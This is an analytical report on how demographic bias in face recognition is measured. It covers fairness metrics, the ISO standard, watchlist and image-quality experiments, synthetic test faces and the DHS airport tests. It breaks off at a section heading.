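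When error rates are just above zero, a summary measure can also rank an algorithm with almost no errors in one group and few in another below an algorithm that is less accurate for both. NIST's 2022 report on summary measures considered how to avoid this, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. NIST found no measure ideal and treated the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the geometric mean across groups as the leading candidate.

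The worst-to-best ratio also tends to grow with the number of groups, especially when the groups are small. If every group has the same true error rate and about ten expected errors, chance alone typically gives a ratio of about 1.4 with two groups. With 50 groups, the ratio is usually above 4, because some groups will have unusually many errors by chance and others unusually few. Dividing people into finer groups can also reveal real differences that a broader average hides, so a high ratio across many groups may reflect chance, real differences or both.

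A supplier can therefore look better by reporting fewer groups. Biometric Update reports that the vendor Corsight AI announced equal false match rates for Black and white test groups, for both men and women. That claim is compatible with NIST's July 2022 results, which covered more groups and showed a false match rate for Corsight's worst group of 20.63 times the geometric mean.

Merging groups can have the same effect. Howard and colleagues give an example with error counts of 5, 5 and 10, which have a Gini coefficient of 0.25. Merging the first two groups gives counts of 10 and 10, and the coefficient falls to 0. Their example works because it uses counts. If the numbers were error rates, merging the first two groups would leave rates of 5 and 10. A tester who wanted to hide a gap in rates would merge a high-rate group with a low-rate one. For example, if three groups have rates of 1, 9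 and 5 and the first two are the same size, merging those two leaves rates of 5 and 5, and the coefficient falls from 0.53 to 0. Howard and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a Gini coefficient also state the groups and their sizes.

The Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR) can obscure large relative differences in false match rates, because it adds the absolute gaps in false matches and misses, and operators set thresholds that make false matches much rarer. For one algorithm in the NIST data, FNMR ranged from 1.29% to 6.54% across eight groups, a gap of 0.0525. FMR ranged from 0.001% to 0.05%. The highest FMR was 50 times the lowest, but the gap was only 0.00049. With equal weights, the FDR is about 0.9735, and eliminating the difference in FMR would raise it only to about 0.9738.

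Raising α makes false matches outweigh misses only near the very top of its range. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel suggest a high α for border control, where false matches are critical, and a low one for a cash machine. But at α = 0.9, the misses in this example still contribute about 12 times as much as the false matches, so an agency using that value would be choosing an algorithm almost entirely on its misses. Across the 126 algorithms, Howard and colleagues found that the median contribution of false matches passed half only when α reached 0.99.

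Ratios and Gini coefficients largely avoid this, because they measure each error relative to its own level. Howard and colleagues set three criteria for a summary measure: both errors contribute in an intuitive way, the scale has recognisable reference points such as a minimum and maximum, and the measure still works when a group has no errors. They concluded that only their own measure met all three. None of the criteria concerns whether a score carries over to another set of people.

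### What the international standard requires

ISO/IEC 19795-10, the standard for measuring differences between demographic groups, specifies how to run and report a test but doesn't set a pass mark. Before the test, the tester must write a plan that names the groups, the error rates and measures of interest, the size of difference the test is meant to detect and the target sample size. The tester must also report any way the test conditions differ from those in which the system will operate, because this may change the size of the differences between groups.

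The standard covers the simple difference and ratio for two groups. For more than two, it covers the largest error rate relative to the geometric mean, and the Gini coefficient. It also covers how to calculate uncertainty. Measures that combine several differentials into one overall score, as the FDR does, appear only in a non-binding annex. Vemury and Howard had already called these aggregate measures "deprecated" in the 2022 draft.

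Researchers who follow the standard can therefore still report different measures. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* uses the Gini coefficient, while *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) relies mainly on measures of FMR and notes that the standard does not prescribe a single measure. A regulator or buyer may set a limit on differences using one of the standard's methods. Until one does, a buyer who reads that a supplier's test conformed to the standard knows that the test followed certain rules, but not how large the differences were. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel likewise declined to set a threshold for fairness. They considered the 20% rule of thumb in US employment guidance but rejected it as unrealistic for biometrics.

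### The 2026 comparison of 19 measures

Fime, a product testing and certification company, worked with academic partners on a broader comparison, described in its *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems*. They evaluated 19 measures under varied real-world conditions and found that different measures led to different conclusions. The right measure depended on the type of bias, and the researchers offer a framework for choosing one. According to Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, the result shows that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias.

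That agrees with the arithmetic above, where a system with one badly served group and a system with several rank differently depending on the formula. Fime's public summary gives the conclusion but not the size of the disagreements, so it supports a general warning more than a preference for any particular measure. Choosing a measure to fit the bias is also difficult in practice, because the buyer first has to know which groups do badly and by how much. A buyer who knows that already has the group error rates that the single number was supposed to replace.

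An unrelated paper with a similar title, *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), examines how reliable such measures are using one well-known algorithm, FaceNet. Using a single algorithm keeps the focus on the measures, but it means the paper can't show how often a buyer's ranking of several products would change from one measure to another.

### Whether a ranking carries over

A ranking that predicts the order of systems in live use should at least stay the same when the test set changes. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel provide a small check of this, having scored three open algorithms and a commercial product from Rank One on three collections of photographs. They averaged the FDR over a range of thresholds, weighting both types of error equally.

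| System | MEDS II: Black and white men | MORPH: men from four ethnic groups | MOBIO: women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.991 (1st) | 0.938 (1st) | 0.96 (2nd) |
| ResNet-50 | 0.985 (2nd) | 0.926 (2nd) | 0.92 (4th) |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 0.959 (4th) | 0.82 (3rd) | 0.93 (3rd) |
| Rank One | 0.97 (3rd) | 0.81 (4th) | 0.97 (1st) |

The top two places are the same on both collections that compare ethnic groups. On MOBIO, which compares women and men, Rank One moves from last to first. This change could have several causes, because MOBIO uses mobile phone photographs and includes only 152 people. The margins at the top are also small. Still, a buyer who looked only at ethnic differences would have learned little about the ranking by sex.

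Rank One's last place on MORPH also depends on the range of thresholds. At thresholds set for an FMR between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, its FDR was at least 0.99, as was ArcFace's. Its low average came from looser thresholds, at which up to one in ten non-mated comparisons matched. The EU's limit for border checks, 1 in 2,000, falls within the stricter range, so the first-placed and last-placed systems would have had nearly the same FDR at a border agency's threshold. Even with an FDR of 0.99, however, the ratio between the groups' false match rates can be large.

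*Fairness Index Measures to Evaluate Bias in Biometric Recognition* (2023) proposes weights based on how many people from each group are in the test set, to reduce the effect of imbalance there. These weights don't account for how many people from each group will pass a particular gate. An agency can estimate error rates for its own mix of travellers from the individual group rates, but not from a Gini coefficient alone, because many different sets of rates give the same coefficient.

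## Experiments that change the watchlist and the image quality

A border agency can predict the overall error rate at a gate from each group's error rate and its own mix of travellers. For a watchlist, it also has to know who is on the list and how the camera affects image quality. The list matters because the algorithm compares each passer-by with everyone on it, and people are more likely to be falsely matched with someone of their own sex and origin. Researchers have tested the effect of the list by varying who is on it while keeping the photographs good, and the effect of image quality by degrading good photographs.

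### The chance of a false alert

Take a person from group i who is not on the list. Let FMRᵢⱼ be the false match rate between members of group i and members of group j. The chance that this person does not match one particular member of group j is 1 − FMRᵢⱼ. If the list contains nⱼ members of group j and the comparisons are independent, the chance of matching none of them is (1 − FMRᵢⱼ)^nⱼ. Multiplying these terms over all the groups on the list gives the chance of matching nobody, and a false alert is what remains:

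FPIRᵢ = 1 − (1 − FMRᵢ₁)^n₁ × (1 − FMRᵢ₂)^n₂ × …

When false matches are rare, this is close to a simple sum:

FPIRᵢ ≈ n₁ × FMRᵢ₁ + n₂ × FMRᵢ₂ + …

Both versions appear in NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, a technical note from 2022.

Suppose a person has an FMR of 1 in a million with their own group and 1 in 10 million with everyone else. If 1,000 people on a list of 10,000 are from the person's group, the chance of a false alert is about 0.001 + 0.0009, or 0.19%. If 5,000 are from the person's group, and the algorithm and threshold stay the same, the chance rises to about 0.005 + 0.0005, or 0.55%.

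An algorithm that shows no demographic differential in a one-to-one test can still produce one in a search if the watchlist contains more people from one group than another. For example, an algorithm might have a false match rate of 1 in a million within group A and within group B, and 1 in 10 million between them. With a watchlist of 10,000 people, 90% of them from A, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) would be about 0.91% for members of A and 0.19% for members of B.

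The number of false alerts also depends on who walks past. If 100,000 people who are not on this list pass the camera and 90% of them are from A, about 830 will set off an alert. If 90% are from B, about 260 will. An operator can apply the formula to its own list and passers-by. This kind of reweighting also matters for searches of the UK Police National Database.

The demographic makeup of a watchlist matters because false matches are more common within groups than between them. If the rate were the same for every pair of people, only the length of the list would matter, and NIST notes that experts widely consider this true of fingerprints and irises. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2020) compared face and iris recognition on 333 volunteers. All five commercial face algorithms gave higher scores to pairs of different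 people who shared the same gender and race, while an iris algorithm did not. Patterns linked to gender and race accounted for only about 10% of the variation in the face scores. Removing those patterns reduced the effect, but it also brought the scores for same-person and different-person pairs closer together, which would reduce accuracy somewhat.

In a later presentation, Howard and Sirotin (2022) reported that four out of five false positives involved two people of the same race and gender. They pointed out that this makes a human reviewer's job harder, because the wrong candidate usually looks plausible.

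The formula fails for search algorithms that do not compare the probe with each reference separately, which NIST says are a significant minority. If such an algorithm keeps its FPIR constant as the list grows, the formula wrongly predicts a rise. These algorithms need a search test, and the results depend on the database the tester chooses. According to an annex to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), three of the search experiments used databases containing two groups in equal proportion. This deliberately removed the effect of an uneven list, so a police force can't use those results to predict the effect of its own uneven list.

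### The 2021 watchlist experiment

In *The Watchlist Imbalance Effect in Biometric Face Identification*, Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021) checked the formula against real searches. They used MORPH, a research collection of mugshot-style photographs, and kept about 13,000 people whose pictures roughly met passport standards. They removed twins, duplicates and mislabelled images. They ran the open-source ArcFace algorithm at a threshold that gave an overall FMR of 0.1%.

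At that threshold the FMR was 0.414% between women, 0.115% between men and 0.031% between a woman and a man. The researchers then built lists of up to 2,000 people, in which women made up 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90%, and searched them for people who were not on them. They repeated this ten times with different people.

The table shows the results for lists of 1,000. The values in the formula columns are calculated from the three false match rates. Those in the measured columns are the formula values minus the gaps the researchers report between formula and experiment.

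| Women on the list | Women's FPIR, formula | Women's FPIR, measured | Men's FPIR, formula | Men's FPIR, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 39% | 66% | 50% |
| 25% | 72% | 53% | 61% | 46% |
| 50% | 89% | 66% | 52% | 39% |
| 75% | 96% | 72% | 41% | 30% |
| 90% | 98% | 75% | 33% | 23% |

Women's one-to-one false match rate (FMR) was almost four times men's. When the watchlist had equal numbers of women and men, women's false positive identification rate (FPIR) was only 1.7 times men's. It was more than three times men's when women made up 90% of the watchlist, but when men made up 90%, men had more false alerts than women. A buyer who knew only the one-to-one result would have misjudged the size of the difference for all three watchlists, and its direction for the one that was 90% men.

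The formula overestimates every rate in the table, by 10 to 24 percentage points, but its ratio of women's to men's rates is about right. The overestimates probably arise because the comparisons aren't independent. Some faces resemble many others and some resemble hardly any, so false matches are concentrated among the same people. Suppose women's FMR averages 0.4%. If every woman has exactly that rate, a search against 500 women gives a false alert 87% of the time. If half of the women have a rate of 0.8% and the other half never match anyone, the average is still 0.4%, but only 49% of searches give a false alert.

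The formula predicts relative differences between the sexes very accurately, but it is less accurate for skin tone than Drozdowski and colleagues conclude. The FMR was 0.166% for pairs of dark-skinned people, 0.021% for pairs of light-skinned people and 0.004% for mixed pairs. For a list of 1,000 people split evenly between the two groups, the formula gives an FPIR of 57% for dark-skinned people and 12% for light-skinned people, a ratio of almost 5. The measured rates were about 48% and 19%, a ratio of 2.5. For a list that was 90% light-skinned, the formula gives about 18% for both groups, but the measured rates were about 29% for light-skinned people and 16% for dark-skinned people. The researchers suspect that the light-skinned part of the collection contained some chance lookalikes, or that the low starting FMR contributed to the mismatch, but they leave the question open.

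A difference in false match rates between dark-skinned and light-skinned groups does not mean that skin tone is the cause. In *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*, Krishnapriya and colleagues rated the skin tone of African American men in the same collection. They found hardly any difference between men in the pairs most likely to match falsely and men in ordinary pairs.

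The researchers took their threshold from guidance for border gates. No operator would use it for a watchlist, because on an even list of 1,000 it would flag two out of three innocent women. At a threshold suited to a watchlist, false matches are rare and the formula is close to a simple sum, so it should be more accurate because it depends much less on the assumption of independence. The experiment supports this indirectly, since the formula's error on lists of 100 was never more than about 5 percentage points.

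This is also an old result from one algorithm. The direction of the effect has held up better than the exact percentages probably will. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews more recent work on list size and finds the same mechanism. As a list grows, the highest score from a wrong person rises, while the score of the right person stays about the same.

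Drozdowski and colleagues suggest two remedies: varying the threshold by demographic group and adding synthetic faces to balance the watchlist. Synthetic faces seem unlikely to help. Adding synthetic women to a mostly male list creates extra false matches for women without removing any for men. If officers ignore alerts that point to a synthetic face, the additions have no effect. Group thresholds could work, but the system would need a recorded or estimated demographic group for everyone who walks past.

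### Why a search can rank the groups differently

Many police searches have no threshold and return the most similar faces. The search goes wrong if a stranger scores higher than the right person. Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of search in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, using three open algorithms, again on MORPH. Each person's newest photograph was the probe, and the older ones were the references.

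Document-quality photographs produced too few errors to compare. The researchers therefore measured the separation between mated and non-mated scores, as Albiero and colleagues had done, so a higher value is again better. For each search, they used only the highest score from a wrong person and the highest score from the right person. These are the results for ArcFace.

| Group | One-to-one | Search | Search, equal numbers |
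|---|---|---|---|
| African American men | 9.94 | 9.98 | 9.55 |
| Caucasian men | 9.21 | 8.50 | 8.43 |
| Caucasian women | 8.35 | 7.28 | 6.84 |
| African American women | 8.40 | 6.93 | 6.82 |

In the last column, every group has 2,797 people with one probe and one reference each. The original collection had about 6.4 photographs per African American man and about 4 per person in the other groups, and extra references make the right person easier to find. With equal numbers of people and photographs, the groups stay in the same order, but the gap between the two groups of men narrows.

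The results for men show why a one-to-one differential need not reappear in a one-to-many search. With a single threshold for everyone, Caucasian men had the lowest FMR and African American men the second lowest, but in the search African American men were the least likely to be misidentified. Earlier studies had found that African American men have higher non-mated and mated scores than Caucasian men. Higher non-mated scores produce more false matches when the threshold is fixed. In a search without a threshold, another person's image must score higher than the correct person's image to cause an error, and the higher mated scores make that harder.

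The two groups of women are almost equal in the last column, but errors occur at the extremes, which averages can hide. Bhatta and colleagues also measured the distance between the highest non-mated scores and the lowest mated ones, leaving out the most extreme thousandth of each. With equal numbers, this distance was about 0.06 for both groups of men, 0.018 for Caucasian women and −0.044 for African American women. The negative value means that the two sets of scores overlapped for African American women, so they were the group at greatest risk of being confused with someone else.

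### Blurred and low-resolution probes

Bhatta and colleagues then degraded the probe images but not the reference images, which is roughly the situation when police compare a security camera frame with a mugshot. They blurred the probes in five steps and, in a separate test, shrank them from 224 × 224 pixels to as little as 28 × 28.

Blur and lower resolution reduced mated scores but hardly changed non-mated scores. Once the two sets of scores began to overlap, errors rose sharply. With ArcFace, more than 1% of searches for women in both racial groups put the wrong person first at the strongest blur, and more than 10% did at 28 × 28 pixels. The difference between women and men was much larger than the difference between African American and Caucasian people. Women's mated and non-mated scores were already closer together, so a drop in mated scores that was too small to cause errors for men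 still caused them for women. The other two algorithms showed the same pattern, even though their developers had designed the training to take image quality into account.

The researchers call these errors false positive identifications, but the figures are not FPIRs in the watchlist sense, because everyone they searched for was in the database and the system had no threshold. A search without a threshold always returns a wrong candidate when the person isn't in the database, so the true error rate in police work depends on how often investigators search for people who aren't in it.

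The test was also easier than real use in one respect, because the researchers had already located and aligned the faces. A real detector might miss a face of 28 pixels altogether. Artificial blur leaves out much of what differs between filming days, and those differences matter in the Essex Police tests.

Three of the same researchers have since degraded the reference images as well, and found that accuracy decreased and demographic disparities increased. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) cites their paper.

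In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) generated synthetic faces and altered their contrast, brightness, blur, pose and resolution one at a time. They searched for each altered face in a database of 167 good-quality faces, using ArcFace with a fixed threshold. Half of the people they searched for were not in the database. They repeated the experiment 256 times with fresh samples.

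False positives peaked near the original image quality and generally fell as the images got worse, although low contrast or high brightness, which wash out an image, could produce many of them. Black women had the most false positives and white men often had the fewest, but the gap narrowed as quality fell. Misses rose as quality fell, especially with blur and low resolution, and the gaps between groups widened. Black and Asian women had the most misses.

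These results are consistent with those of Bhatta and colleagues once we account for whether the search uses a score threshold. Blur lowers the right person's score. With a threshold, that score often falls below it and the search returns nobody, which is a miss. Without a threshold, the search still returns somebody, and blur makes that person more likely to be a stranger. The same poor security camera image of a woman can therefore lead to no suspect with a threshold and to the wrong suspect without one.

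The 2025 experiment is useful mainly for showing this pattern. Its probes were altered copies of the synthetic pictures in the database, so the faces did not differ in age or expression. A classifier assigned the race and gender labels. The database was also small and contained mostly white faces, so the results mix the effect of the database with the effect of the algorithm.

For searches without a threshold, *Are You In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) explores another way to detect that the person in the probe is not in the database. If the top candidate has several photographs in the database, the method uses the ranks of the others. In searches with a good probe, when the top two results were photographs of the same candidate, the person was in the database about 85% of the time. The trend persisted with degraded probes for the best algorithms. The 85% would fall if investigators mostly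 searched for people who are not in the database.

### Real video from Brazil

Researchers can use artificial blur to change one thing at a time, but real video has many defects at once. In *UFPR-PEs*, Diano, Biesseck and colleagues (2026) collected compressed public videos of 5,103 elected Brazilian politicians and searched for their faces among 70,861 official portraits. The politicians had declared their own race or colour in election records, using Brazilian census categories. One of these, *parda*, has no exact equivalent in American or European classifications.

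The researchers divided 547,519 video images by difficulty. An ArcFace-trained algorithm put the right person first for 99.97% of the easy images, 98.97% of the medium ones and 19.1% of the hard ones. On the easy and medium images, accuracy was close to perfect for every group. On the hard images, it was highest for white politicians, lower for Black and *parda* politicians, and lowest for those in the yellow and indigenous categories.

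Like the blur experiments, this result shows that group gaps can be very small on good images and large on bad ones. The 19.1% is not a forecast for security cameras, because the researchers sorted the images by their similarity score with the right portrait. The hard images, about 5% of the total, are therefore those on which an algorithm had already done badly.

The ranking of the groups by accuracy also changed with the task. When the person in the video might or might not be in the database, indigenous politicians had the highest accuracy instead of one of the lowest, and those in the yellow category had the lowest. The two categories together make up about 1% of Brazil's population, so small samples may explain part of this. Because the result comes from one algorithm and such small groups, it is weak evidence of which group will do worst, but it gives operators a reason to test the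 exact kind of search they plan to run.

### Synthetic faces as substitutes

Collecting poor-quality photographs of thousands of people from every group is expensive and raises privacy problems, so testers would like to use computer-generated faces instead. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, from November 2026, tests how well this works. Zeno Geradts of the Netherlands Forensic Institute generated images of 4,991 fictional people from 18 ancestry groups, with each person shown in passport photographs, edited everyday scenes, degraded CCTV stills and simulated video. He ran a commercial forensic system and seven open algorithms on the images, setting the threshold for each type of image to give an overall FMR of 0.1%.

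On CCTV stills and video, South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces had two to three times the average FMR, and European faces had almost no false matches. Geradts then ran the commercial system on FairFace, a collection of real photographs sorted into seven racial categories, and compared the groups' FMR rankings with those from the synthetic images. The rank correlation between synthetic and real FMRs was 0.75 for the edited scenes and 0.57 for the CCTV stills.

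A rank correlation of 1 means that both tests put the groups in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. With n groups, and d for the difference between a group's two ranks, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (the sum of d²) ÷ [n × (n² − 1)].

For seven groups, a correlation of 0.75 could mean that one group moves three places in the ranking, the three it passes each move one, and two others swap. A correlation of 0.57 could mean that six of the seven groups are each two places from their correct rank. A tester can therefore use the synthetic faces to identify roughly which groups have high false match rates, but can't rely on them to identify the group with the highest. The 0.75 is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.93. The 0.57 may partly reflect a mismatch, because Geradts did not run the commercial system on degraded versions of the real photographs.

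A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the differences, which the synthetic faces reproduced less well. The image generator made the faces in some groups too similar, and Geradts had to discard 70% of the West African candidates as near-duplicates, against 26% of the Northern European ones. Faces that look too alike produce false matches, so part of the measured differential came from the generator. When he gave the same descriptions to a second generator, the group differences in how strongly a match counts as evidence were about half as large.

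Synthetic faces can also hide a difference. The groups hardly differed on the synthetic passport photographs, whereas NIST finds large differences in false matches on good-quality real portraits. One possible reason is that Geradts cleaned the data by removing people whose reference portraits were too similar to someone else's. Pairs of similar portraits are the most likely to produce false matches on passport photographs.

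Real photographs are also an imperfect benchmark. Because FairFace does not record who is in each picture, Geradts had to guess which very similar images showed the same person and exclude them. The commercial system's FMR was 8.7 times as high for the worst group as for the best with one cut-off, and 15.7 times as high with a slightly looser one. He also tested six open algorithms on two collections of celebrity photographs with known identities. The figures are each group's FMR relative to the average.

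| Group | BFW | RFW |
|---|---|---|
| Indian | 1.70 | 1.14 |
| Asian | 1.41 | 1.07 |
| Black or African | 0.72 | 1.63 |
| White | 0.17 | 0.13 |

White faces had by far the fewest false matches in both collections. But with the same algorithms, Black faces had a below-average rate in one collection and the highest rate in the other. Anyone who had tested on only one of them could have been badly wrong about Black faces. An agency can reasonably use a substitute population of either kind to decide which groups to look at first and to compare algorithms before buying one. But it still needs photographs from its own cameras to measure the difference between groups there.

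A test also needs to check which photographs the system leaves out. At its default setting, the commercial system found no usable face in 22% of Geradts's images, mostly small faces in CCTV stills and video. Lowering the minimum distance between the eyes cut this to 3.3%. A tester who kept the default and counted only successful comparisons would have dropped many of the images on which the groups differed most.

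## Airport border checks: simulation, volunteer tests and live travel

An airport system can fail an honest traveller because the camera does not obtain a usable photograph or because the algorithm does not match the photograph to the right person. In either case, the traveller has to try again or see a member of staff. Simulations with stored photographs mostly measure matching failures, while tests with volunteers can measure both kinds. Data from live travel cover real passengers, but almost all false matches go undetected.

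### A simulated departure gate

In late 2018 the United States began a pilot in which a camera at the gate photographs passengers boarding international flights. The system searches for each face in a small database of the people booked on that flight. A match replaces the boarding pass and, for visa holders, records their departure. Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, simulated 567 of these departures with photographs of real travellers.

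Each simulated flight had a database of arrival photographs of 420 people, a reasonable load for a large long-haul jet. Every database was searched with the same set of more than 127,000 departure photographs. At most 420 of the people in that set were on any one flight, so nearly all the searches were non-mated. Everyone on a flight held travel documents from the same region of the world. Real flights are partly like this, since a flight to Japan carries more East Asian passengers than a flight to Nigeria does. Grouping passengers by region also makes the test harder, because similar faces produce more false matches.

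The researchers ran 29 algorithms and set each one's threshold so that its FPIR was 0.03%. To find that threshold, they took the highest score from each of about 72 million non-mated searches and used roughly the 21,600th highest of these scores.

The simulation also used a much larger database of 42,000 people to represent a security checkpoint, where the system has to recognise everyone expected in the airport over several hours. The table gives miss rates for three of the algorithms at the same false positive identification rate (FPIR).

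| Algorithm | 420 people, several photographs each | 420 people, one photograph each | 42,000 people, one photograph each |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionLabs, 2021 | 0.02% | 0.13% | 0.61% |
| NEC, 2018 | 0.99% | 1.29% | 1.78% |
| Rank One, 2020 | 0.31% | 1.06% | 5.71% |

The VisionLabs algorithm identified every passenger on 545 of the 567 flights when it had several photographs of each person. A 2007 US law requires officials to verify 97% of exits, and almost every algorithm would have met that requirement at the gate.

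The checkpoint is harder because each search covers 42,000 people instead of 420, which gives 100 times as many chances of a false match. If an algorithm compares the probe with each reference separately, an FPIR of 1 in 3,333 requires an FMR of about 1 in 1.4 million at the gate and about 1 in 140 million at the checkpoint. The operator has to raise the threshold to reach the lower FMR, which causes more misses. Algorithms differ in how much accuracy they lose at stricter thresholds, which is why Rank One's algorithm did better than NEC's at the gate but much worse at the checkpoint. An airport that wanted to extend its gate system to the security line could not rely on the gate results to choose a supplier.

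### Differences by sex and region in the simulation

Among passengers with several reference photographs each, many algorithms missed women more often than men, but the gap shrank as the algorithms improved.

| Algorithm | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Idemia, June 2018 | 6.79% | 3.70% |
| NEC, October 2018 | 0.72% | 1.15% |
| Idemia, January 2020 | 0.30% | 0.13% |
| Idemia, March 2021 | 0.03% | 0.02% |

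The January 2020 algorithm missed women more than twice as often as men. On a flight with 210 women and 210 men, it would miss an average of about 0.6 women and 0.3 men. Misses also varied little by region. With the NEC algorithm, flights to Central America had slightly more misses, possibly by chance. As in NIST's 2019 study, Grother and colleagues caution that older reference photographs may explain some of the regional differences.

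False matches varied much more. For most algorithms, women's false positive identification rate (FPIR) was two or three times men's, though the gap was notably smaller for algorithms from Microsoft, NEC and Cognitec. Asian women commonly had ten times the FPIR of European men. For one Canon algorithm, group rates ranged from about 0.007% to 0.2%, a factor of about 30, whereas most of the rates for the NEC algorithm were between 0.02% and 0.07%.

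A second Canon algorithm had an FPIR of about 0.3% for Asian women, which Grother and colleagues estimate would cause one or two false matches per flight. That estimate is probably too high for passengers at the right gate, because their own photographs are in the database and somebody else's would have to score higher to cause a false match. However, the simulation may understate the regional differences. The departure photographs came from travellers of every region, so many of the faces searched against an East Asian flight's database were not East Asian. A stranger from the same region as the passengers would therefore have a better chance of boarding than the simulated rate suggests.

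When NIST announced the results, it said that "demographic differences in the dataset have little effect". This is fair for misses by the better algorithms, but not for false matches, which the announcement did not discuss in this connection. Grother and colleagues broke their results down by sex and region only for the databases of 420 people, so the results do not show whether the gaps in misses reappear at a checkpoint, where the threshold is stricter.

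### What the simulation could not include

A miss rate calculated from stored photographs leaves out travellers whom the camera failed to photograph. During visits to five airports in June 2019, some cameras did not trigger at all, and others did so only after the passenger had stepped away and come back. Children stood on tiptoe to reach a camera mounted above five feet. Airline staff sent some very tall or short passengers, and some with children, straight to a manual check, so the stored photographs may include too few of the people who were hardest to photograph.

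NIST did not know which cameras had taken the pictures, so it could not compare the cameras. In NIST's announcement, Grother called cameras "an influential variable" and recommended that officials run their own tests. Other gaps may have made the simulation too pessimistic. NIST had no passport or visa portraits to use as references, which a real system may have. It also tested prototypes rather than the algorithm in use at the gates. A 2019 plan to give NIST that algorithm and real images fell through for several reasons, including the pandemic.

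### The Homeland Security tests with volunteers

In January 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published results for eight of its 14 uses of face recognition and face capture. HSToday's *Results of 2024 Report on DHS’s Use of Facial Recognition* lists five border systems among them: boarding gates for departing flights, entry checks at airports, entry checks for pedestrians at land borders, and a portal and a mobile app for Global Entry, the programme for pre-approved travellers. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs two others for airport security. DHS tested the most significant of the eight at its Maryland Test Facility.

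The TSA tests involved more than 1,600 volunteers over 2023 and 2024, according to Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025). One system, CAT-2, compares a live photograph of a passenger at the security checkpoint with the one on their identity document. The other, PreCheck Touchless, was still a prototype. The table combines results by demographic group from Nextgov, the government technology site MeriTalk and Biometric Update's *DHS releases ‘comprehensive’ report on use of face biometric systems*.

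| System | Step | Group with lower success | Group with higher success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-2 identity check | Matching | Black volunteers, 98% | White volunteers, over 99% |
| Border systems | Matching | Darker skin, 98% | Lighter skin, over 99% |
| Global Entry portals | Matching | Ages 18 to 30, 97% | Other ages, over 99% |
| PreCheck Touchless | Capture | Lowest group, 88% | Highest group, 97% |

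The volunteers reported their own race. The skin tone results apply to only some of the five border systems. In the border tests, every group had a matching success rate of at least 97%.

The largest gap by far was in capture. Before PreCheck Touchless tries to match a photograph, a separate algorithm checks that the photograph contains a face. This worked 93% of the time overall but less often for volunteers with darker skin, and the rate also varied with race, gender and age. Once the system had a photograph, matching worked more than 99% of the time.

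The two steps combine by multiplication:

first-attempt success = share of travellers photographed × share matched among those photographed.

If matching works 99% of the time in every group, the group with a capture rate of 88% succeeds on the first attempt about 87% of the time, and the group with a capture rate of 97% succeeds about 96% of the time. A test of the matching algorithm alone would have shown no difference between the groups. The volunteer test revealed a problem that TSA could fix before the system left its pilot phase. The agency responded by letting staff take the photograph manually, which adds two or three seconds, and planned to try other face detection algorithms.

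### How much a gap of one or two points means

Eric Hysen, who had been DHS's chief information officer, argued in a post about the report that the systems "performed extremely well for diverse demographic groups". The agency argues that matching failures are rare in every group and cause travellers little trouble. An identity check with CAT-2 took 23 seconds on average, and every group's average was within a few seconds of that. An officer sorts out any failure, and travellers can opt out. Grother and colleagues made a similar argument about boarding gates in 2021, pointing out that a passenger can try again.

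Many travellers who fail a face check once will fail again, because an old passport photograph or a badly placed camera is still there on the second attempt. A second attempt therefore helps less than it would if the two attempts were independent. In that case, if a group's miss rate were 2%, only 0.04% of its members would fail twice.

CAT-2 failed to match about 2% of Black volunteers and less than 1% of white volunteers. At these rates, it would send about 2,000 of every 100,000 Black travellers to an officer, compared with fewer than 1,000 of every 100,000 white travellers.

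The tests were too small to settle whether gaps of this size are real. DHS designed the border tests to reliably detect only differences of 5% or more, and acknowledged that it couldn't tell whether smaller ones reflected true differences in performance. A tester needs about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 98% and 99%, at the usual 5% significance level. The TSA test had about 1,600 people altogether. If 300 of them were Black and six of those failed to match, the observed failure rate would be 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 4.3%.

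Nextgov reports that the CAT-2 results "did not significantly vary" by age, gender, race or skin tone. With samples of this size, that rules out a large gap in misses, although one group's low miss rate could still be twice another's. The agency can therefore claim that no group fails often, but it has much weaker grounds for claiming that the groups fail equally often. The 98% figure also doesn't prove racial bias in CAT-2.

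The rates that these three outlets took from the report all describe how often the system successfully photographed or matched volunteers. None of them measures false matches, the errors for which NIST finds the largest differences between groups. A gate that accepted everyone, including impostors, would score 100% on the matching figures in every group.

The volunteers' photographs could provide a rough estimate of the overall FMR. Comparing each of the 1,600 live pictures with the identity photographs of the other 1,599 people gives about 2.6 million non-mated comparisons. At an FMR of 0.003%, about 77 of these would falsely match. A group of 100 people gives only 9,900 comparisons among its own members, with 0.3 expected false matches at the same rate. The test could therefore miss a tenfold difference in a group that small, although it would easily detect a rate as high as the 1 in 72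 that NIST measured for Nigerian women over 65 with one algorithm.

### The 2025 oversight report

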